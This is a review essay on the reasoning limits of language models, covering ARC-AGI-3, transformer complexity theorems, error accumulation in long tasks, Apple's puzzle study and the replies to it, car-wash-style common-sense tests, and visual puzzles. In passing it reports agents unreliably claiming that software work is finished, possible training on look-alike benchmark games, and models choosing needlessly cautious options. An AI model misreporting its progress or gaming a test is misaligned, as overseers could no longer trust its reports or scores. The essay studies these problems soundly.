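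Programming skill was useful for more than coding tasks in these runs. Writing a program helps only with problems that someone can state precisely. Nobody stated the problem in tu93, so Astra had to work out the rules before it could write them into programs, which then did the searching and checking. A person who had worked out the same rules would still have to plan each route in their head.

But it is less clear that training on code gave Astra the ability to find the rules. Astra apparently did not need to run programs to reach 99.9%, since the foundation describes a sandbox only in the PRO-LONG runs. Models could also write code well long before they could play these games. By March 2026, companies were widely using coding agents, but the best model scored 0.50% on the games. The Standard harness limited those models' scores, but Sol reached only 38.3% in July with better memory, which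 suggests that memory was not their only problem.

The code-like notes have more than one possible source. Mathematics and written records of chess games use similar notation, and a short notation is also useful because it leaves room for more information. To test whether the notation helps, researchers could have Astra write its notes in ordinary sentences of the same total length and see whether its score falls sharply. To find out whether Astra's use of the notation came from code, they would need matched models trained with and without code, like those in the experiments on transfer.

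The games also suit a programmer unusually well. A grid of coloured cells is easy to store as a table of numbers, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. An office has none of these properties. A new employee who wants to know why a manager rejected a proposal cannot go back and try another version under the same conditions, and the manager may react differently next time.

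### Whether Astra's score shows general intelligence

According to Constantin, OpenAI declared "the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the games are narrow in scope and format, have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

In its report on human performance, the foundation cited the gap between people and models as evidence that "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When a model closed the gap, the foundation said that this did not prove AGI. A critic could accuse it of changing its standard, but it had already made clear at launch that a saturated test would not be proof of AGI. The position is also logically sound. If AGI means being able to acquire any skill a human can, one family of games that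 people can learn and a model cannot is enough to rule it out, while success at those games removes only that one counterexample.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so its definition doesn't rest on games either. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, the two scores do not settle whether Astra meets that standard. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. The ARC score is therefore weak evidence of AGI under either organisation's definition.

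The evidence is much stronger for a narrower claim, that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game about as well as people can, but it depends on how unfamiliar the games were. A program can check whether a model has completed a level and reward it, so a developer could build thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude systems trained this way. Its analysis of Astra does not establish whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. The foundation also acknowledges a small risk that the private games leak, because models play them through their makers' servers.

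In its spring paper, the foundation argued that a reasoning model can master a domain if it knows enough about it and training can supply exact feedback, whereas human reasoning is not tied to domain knowledge in this way. If Astra had no practice at such games, its result is strong evidence against this claimed difference. If it had practised on thousands of them, the result is consistent with the theory and mainly shows that training can teach another checkable skill. Testing it on a new set of games in a different format, which no developer had seen, would help to decide between these explanations.

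As of 20 November 2026, the foundation's results still covered only the three existing tests. In September, the foundation was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints from users of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that reached 100% in November. They say it interrupts long tasks with strange questions, gives answers that are hard to interpret and repeats the same steps in a loop. It scored 53 on one index of coding agents, the same as GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference between early reviews and public reactions to changes made in the last days before release. The complaints are second-hand and nobody has counted them, but repeating a failed step is a mistake that ARC-AGI-3 penalises. A model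 that avoids this mistake in a game with definite goals may still make it in longer work where nothing signals that a stage is complete.

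## Long chains of reasoning: computational limits and accumulated error

In a long chain of reasoning, a single mistake can spoil the answer. A language model's design also limits how much calculation it can do in sequence before it produces each word. Writing out intermediate steps removes most of that limit but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Why an immediate answer allows only so many steps

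Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer processes every token of the text at the same time and passes its results to the next layer. This parallel design makes training fast, but a model with 100 layers goes through 100 stages of calculation before it writes each token, however long the text is.

Suppose five labelled cups stand in a row and somebody repeatedly swaps two of them. A person would follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer that must give the final order immediately cannot follow them this way once there are more swaps than layers. It could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which would handle 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. But a longer list of swaps needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

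Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class uniform TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems using a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each component checks whether the number of switched-on inputs it receives is above or below a threshold. The proof assumes that the model's numerical precision, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

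This theorem rules out particular tasks only if we also assume conjectures that most theorists believe but no one has proved. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of the input length, then such a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations. If a similar conjecture holds, it cannot follow the cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

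The result concerns exact answers on sufficiently large inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a real model might still solve small cases. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) supports that possibility by showing that a transformer can do tasks like following the cups if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers, so a deep model could in principle handle quite a long input.

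### What a chain of thought adds

Each token a model writes is the result of one pass through its layers and becomes an input to the next pass. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, no pass has to handle more than one swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens.

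| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory (logarithmic in n) |
| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, such as following the cups |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer, with a modified normalisation step and attention that spreads evenly over the tokens it selects. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, adds that a transformer with no limit on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In theory, then, a long enough chain of thought removes the limit, but in practice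 it may take far too much computation, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

### Combining two facts in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists everybody's mother and everybody's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot always answer this simple question if the lists are long enough. The layer has to collect information about professions before it has identified John's mother as Helen, so it would need to carry the whole list of professions to guarantee that Helen's was included.

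For n people, the theorem applies when H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n. Here H is the number of attention heads (the units in a layer that gather information from other tokens), d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the precision of those numbers in bits. If R is the difference between the two sides, the error rate is at least R/(3n log₂ n) for randomly chosen lists and questions.

A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The theorem starts to apply at about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people, the layer must get at least 10% of the questions wrong. Ordinary family trees are far smaller than this. Real models also have many layers, so a second layer can look up Helen after the first has identified her.

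Peng and colleagues also show that, if another widely believed conjecture holds, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot always tell whether some sequence of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the composition argument to several layers by making the chain of lookups longer as the number of layers increases. A chain of thought helps with the question about John because the model can write "Helen" first. For a long cascade of lookups, however, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of steps a single-layer transformer must write grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)). They call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings".

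None of these theorems limits a model that can run programs, because they concern what the model's layers compute, and a program runs on an ordinary computer. A few lines of code can follow the cups through a million swaps, and the model only has to write the code once. It still has to choose the right program and copy the data into it correctly, and the theorems do not show how often it will succeed at either.

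### How small errors add up

Even a model with plenty of steps available has to get them right. Suppose it completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer. It completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement is less than one percentage point and might look like saturation, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that METR's time horizons can keep doubling while progress on short tests slows.

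The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and had to add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven in this experiment, was less than 50% likely to still be correct. It answered without writing any intermediate steps. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate.

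To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100, so earlier mistakes cause further mistakes. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but the same models did worse when some of those answers were wrong. Larger size therefore solved the problem of long text but not the effect of earlier mistakes.

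Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in the models tested. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may have helped. Deleting old turns helped the other models. Telling models to check their previous work gave mixed results and used a lot of text.

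Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,900. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so the models failed at a task that the theorems do not rule out for a transformer working without a chain of thought.

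None of these models is newer than 2025, and keeping a running total is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts at more realistic agent tasks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect of earlier mistakes. They admit that deciding which steps were correct in those tasks is subjective.

### Apple's puzzles

Three months earlier, Apple researchers had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from similar failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking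 pairs of people across a river with limits on who could be left together.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, which does not use extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of all four fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their output limit.

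Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way. But a constant rate of small errors would also produce a sudden collapse in this puzzle, because the shortest solution with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. The table shows the chance of completing that solution without a mistake.

| Discs | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
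|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

One of Apple's own results fits this explanation quite well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine discs. A model that made each move correctly 99.3% of the time would solve 18.2% of the puzzles at eight discs and about 3% at nine.

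*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the explanation more directly by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled randomly so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, and the curve matched a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The fit shows that a collapse need not mean the model has stopped following the method, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

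Error accumulation cannot explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and often made a mistake by the fourth move. The error rate per move evidently differs greatly between puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training. If so, the result is evidence that the models' skill depended on familiarity, a more serious limitation than occasional errors.

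### The replies

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the models in Apple's tests ran out of room to write their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that listing every move is a poor test of whether a model understands the method. It concludes that the tests could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". One of its two authors credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing.

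The objection that the models lacked room to answer is weak for the puzzle sizes where the collapse began. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disc solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, and Apple allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add in a revised version of their paper that the first error in a ten-disc puzzle typically came within the first 100 moves. The objection is stronger at 12 discs. Apple told the models to list every move in both the reasoning and the answer, and writing 4,095 moves twice would take more than 80,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000 limit.

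The critics were right that the river crossing puzzle is unsolvable with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's revision leaves out puzzles of that size, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because the models were already failing with three pairs.

Apple's strongest evidence against the models was that giving them the solution method did not help. Sinha and colleagues think the models already knew the method, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes carrying it out. Apple also found no improvement when it repeated the test on the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less well known. This second test adds little, because the method Apple supplied was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, which takes far more work than copying out a solution.

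Shojaee and colleagues also defended their decision not to let the models run programs, comparing it to a mathematics exam where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is reasonable for these puzzles, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model could recall one. The researchers also doubted that a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. That doubt now looks mistaken, because coding agents have since finished very large programs. A programmer can write a loop that runs a thousand steps without working through each step mentally.

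### The same puzzles in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and checkers. The newest models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy.

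So the collapse also occurred in models newer than those Apple had tested. But all six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether it would fail at the same sizes. Utsho and colleagues' interpretation of the collapse is also doubtful. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow and shallow pattern matching to fail abruptly. But they also note that the probability of solving the Tower of Hanoi is roughly p raised to the number of moves, where p is the probability of getting each move right. A model that reasoned properly but slipped once in a thousand moves would therefore fail abruptly too, with its success rate falling from 77% at eight discs to 2% at twelve.

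### LeCun's argument and the repair of errors

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that error accumulation is fatal to language models. He made the argument in March 2023 posts, which the notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can reduce e, but not to zero. LeCun concluded that the solution is to abandon autoregressive generation, in which a model produces each token from the ones before it. He was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

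This is the same formula as before, with tokens as the steps, and it depends on the same assumptions. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption. The assumption that no error can be repaired matters even more. A commenter on LessWrong's *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning, then notice and correct it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but argues that it describes the wrong system if errors are recoverable.

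Errors accumulate far less when a model can repair them. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 20% chance at each step of getting back on track. Over a long task, it will be on track about 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of the time, and this share won't fall as the task gets longer. Without repair, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 0.004%.

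Apple's records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning contain evidence of both such repair and its limits. On medium-sized puzzles, the model usually tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. On the largest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong solution and used up the rest of its reasoning without finding a correct one. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models that answered without reasoning did worse than LeCun's formula assumes, because their errors caused more errors. The reasoning models did not show this effect.

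Success on long problems is further evidence against the version of the argument in which long answers must fail. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun's opponent cited Mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them in training. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems is a stronger example. If each solution took 10,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require fewer than one fatal error per 400,000 tokens to produce that score. The model either makes very few mistakes or repairs many of them, and in both cases the formula doesn't show that long answers must fail.

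Software around the model can also stop errors from spreading. *LEAD* (2026) describes a procedure that gives the model only the current position of the puzzle and asks for one move, so earlier reasoning cannot mislead it. But a model that sees only the current position may not detect that an earlier move was wrong. Repeating each step and taking a majority vote could catch many such errors. If a model errs once in 1,000 steps and its attempts fail independently, a majority of five would be wrong at most about once in 100 million steps.

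*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of just over a million moves with no errors. Without voting, a single run would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of succeeding. Voting helps less when the attempts share the same mistake, and it brought Sinha and colleagues only marginal gains in the running-total task.

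Mistakes in code are unusually easy to fix because a compiler or a failed test can expose them within seconds. Apple's simulators also checked every move, but only after the model had finished, so the model could not use the results. Many other long tasks also provide little feedback until the work is done. A lawyer who misreads a clause on the first page of a contract may write twenty pages of advice based on that misreading before anything looks wrong. A model doing the same work would have to find the mistake by itself. Agents are unreliable when they report that they have finished software work, which suggests that they are not yet good at this.

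## Tasks that people find easy: everyday questions, altered problems and pictures

Long tasks give a model many chances to make a mistake, but models also get some one-step questions wrong, such as Weeraman's question about walking to the repair shop. Several newer models answer such questions correctly, and the best do about as well as people on a test that pairs each question with a control. The models tested so far are much further behind people on picture puzzles that young children can solve.

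### Changing one feature of a problem

To find out why a model fails, researchers often take a problem that it can solve and change one feature of it. A model that reasons about the problem should keep its answer when they change a name or add an irrelevant detail, and revise it when they change a fact that matters. People also do worse on some altered problems, so a fair comparison subtracts their drop from the model's:

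excess drop = (model's original score − its altered score) − (people's original score − their altered score)

If a model falls from 95% to 75% and people fall from 90% to 85%, the excess drop is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 Apple study, altered elementary word problems. The Yale Review gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis whatever their size, and a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Every model in the study did substantially worse when the problems included such irrelevant details.

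In 2023, researchers gave GPT-4 counterfactual tasks, which change a rule instead. In base 9, for example, 5 + 6 makes 12, because eleven is one nine and two units. GPT-4 added much less accurately in base 9 than in base 10, although the method is the same. Most people would find base 9 harder too, so the drop alone does not prove that GPT-4 had merely memorised sums. These models are now old, and the tests of 2026 focus on everyday decisions.

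### Walk or drive

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants shown in the original post recommended walking. The person should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash too. The question doesn't state this, and the short distance makes walking look sensible.

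*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich), published by a company that sells access to many models, reports the results of asking each model the question ten times. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model, correctly said "drive" every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successor GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the Llama and Mistral models were wrong every time. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were correct.

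Of 10,000 people who chose between the same two answers, 71.5% said "drive". People did far better than the typical model, but more than a quarter still got it wrong. Some probably clicked without much thought.

The models' stated reasons show that both right and wrong answers can be misleading about what a model understood. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", the right answer, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the car might need to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

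By May, more models were passing. Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes single attempts at a 100-foot version in consumer apps. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. Claude Opus 4.8 later gave the right answer and the right reason in a single response in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*. In another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive".

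The later passes are hard to interpret because the question had become famous. A model could learn the answer from online discussions without getting better at noticing what a task requires.

Changing the instructions can also produce the right answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Its success rate over 20 trials rose from 0% to 85%. Telling it about the car and where it was parked raised the rate to only 30%. So the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until the instructions made it consider the goal. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), however, the same technique worked every time when used alone on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0% to 30% of the time inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

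### Taking the hidden fact away

A model would also say "drive" if it had learned to prefer the more cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that this can be tested by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, since the person can then walk there. A model that took the car into account should now say "walk", while one that always prefers driving will still say "drive".

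Their test, CORE-100, consists of 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp". In one version a hidden fact makes the cautious option necessary, and in the other it does not. The score is called selectivity:

S = p(cautious option when necessary) − p(cautious option when unnecessary)

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every question of the car-wash type right but scores 1 − 1 = 0.

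| | Cautious option when necessary | Cautious option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The strongest models rarely missed a hidden fact, and lost points mostly by being needlessly cautious. The human figure is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

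Questions where an object has to be present, as in the car-wash example, remained the hardest. When the cautious option was necessary, the ten models chose it 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other types of hidden fact. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a fact of this type, so not all language models have this weakness.

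Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models, and measured how strongly each one preferred walking. That preference faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and mentioning a car wash only shifted it towards driving across the whole range. Models that based their choice on the need for the car would have preferred driving at every distance, but six of the seven switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres.

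The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving throughout, but only because it just slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop ten metres away. Its score for the coffee shop was +0.9 (the logarithm of the odds in favour of walking). The car wash lowered the score by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten attempts. The distance experiment required models to answer immediately, so its results are weak evidence about models that reason first.

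Results on the paired questions also cast doubt on some apparent remedies. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, including one to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Grading also needs care, because when GPT-5.4 acted as a judge with the hidden fact in its marking guide, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the fact did not apply.

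### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Its test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, the best result among 12 models. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%.

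These figures do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model failed, and had another model disguise the trap better in the questions the first model passed. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. The choice of questions can matter a lot, as Claude Opus 4.6 avoided only 44.5% of the traps in SaliTrap but missed none of the hidden facts in CORE-100. The formats also differ, because CORE-100 offers two possible actions, while SaliTrap requires the model to object to the user's whole plan.

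Even CORE-100 probably overstates the problem, because each of its questions includes a tempting detail that conflicts with a hidden fact, and most everyday questions do not. A realistic error rate would require a random sample of the questions users ask. Selected errors are still evidence against the claim that a model always identifies what a task requires.

SaliTrap also shows that models do not always act on a problem they notice. GLM-5.1 recognised the trap but carried out the task anyway in 44% of cases, and avoided the trap in 27%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it. However, their follow-up questions concerned cases where the model had already mentioned the problem. The model could be expected to state the relevant fact again in those cases, so its answers don't show that it knew the fact in cases where it mentioned no problem.

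### Problems with no answer

Some mathematics problems can't be answered as asked because they contradict themselves, lack a necessary assumption or have several answers when they ask for one. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 340 new problems at graduate and research level, written by mathematicians. It also includes 99 flawed problems, on which a model earned credit only if it identified the flaw.

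Gemini 3 Pro did best on the sound problems, solving 30.4%. On the flawed ones, GLM-5 led with 49.5%, followed by several models at about 43%, including GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 26.6% and Qwen3-235B only 2.7%. These are averages over three attempts. GLM-5 found 73.7% of the flaws at least once, so it missed many flaws on one attempt that it found on another.

More computation helped models solve problems but did not bring similar gains in finding flaws. GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% of sound problems at least once in three attempts, and 29.7% with a longer reasoning allowance and a higher effort setting. Larger Qwen3 models also solved more than smaller ones. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* presents the lack of improvement on flawed problems as a general rule, but Son and colleagues tested the effect only on open models.

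The flawed problems were probably not easy for people. They came from submissions that failed quality control, so the people who wrote them, including professional mathematicians, had presumably missed the flaws. The study tested five teams of people, but not on these problems. A model that called every problem flawed would score 100% on this part. GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the sound problems, and some of its lead may come from rejecting questions more readily.

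As of October 2026, the paper listed no results for newer models. GPT-6 Astra would probably solve far more than 30% of the research-level problems, given its near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath tier. But solving more of those problems gives little reason to expect the same improvement on the flawed ones, because the best solvers in this study were not the best at finding flaws.

### A chess program with impossible positions

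Psychologists call monitoring one's own thinking and changing course when it is going badly metacognition. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that coding agents sometimes lack it. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move.

The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the chess board and its movable pieces, but most often they supplied impossible positions. In one position from Claude Code, it was White's turn although Black was in check. This cannot happen in a legal game, because Black has to get out of check before White can move again.

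The program already included a chess library that could have tested whether each position was legal, and Claude Code had the skill to use it. Yet even after several failures, it kept inventing positions and never wrote the check. A person who was poor at composing chess problems but good at programming would probably have thought to write one.

The example is a single task with no count of trials, and Mineault and colleagues expect that newer models may already have overcome it. GPT-6 Astra did something similar to the missing check when it wrote a program to compare its predictions with the screen in an ARC-AGI-3 game. This shows that a model can monitor its own work, but not how reliably it does so without being told.

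Mineault and colleagues draw broader evidence from METR's time horizons. If every step carries the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The actual ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the researchers attribute people's advantage largely to metacognition. A mixture of more and less skilled people would also lower the ratio, because those who are still on track late in a long task tend to be the skilled ones. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about how people correct themselves.

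### Puzzles in pictures

Many tests with images depend heavily on knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model scored 42.9% on a college-level image test without seeing the images. The paper's own test is meant to avoid this dependence. Its 388 questions are based on textbooks and visual tests for children under 12, and the tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures and counting the blocks in a stack.

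Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions, and 11 leading models answered each question three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Following lines to their ends | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
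| Viewing an object from another side | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Logical patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest programming models of its time, scored 14.2% overall on these puzzles, so coding skill was evidently a very poor predictor of performance on them.

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better, but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the comparison with adults is much more reliable.

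By June 2026, the gap had narrowed. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5% and described it as within 10% of the leader, which would put the best score below 80%. The site listed only four models. The questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. Some of BabyVision's researchers also work for Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

### Seeing and reasoning

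A model can fail a picture puzzle because it misreads the picture or because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees. In one BabyVision puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro misread the picture by switching lines at a crossing, so it matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. It then reasoned correctly that the newspaper belonged to the only bin left.

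Other results also suggest that seeing is a larger problem for models than reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro beat the human average on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which also require reasoning about shapes but can be given to a model as grids of exact numbers. Extra reasoning does little to recover details that a model missed. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 22.2% on BabyVision with reasoning and 19.5% without it. Models also did better when they could state a rule in words, for example that a pattern rotates by the same amount each time.

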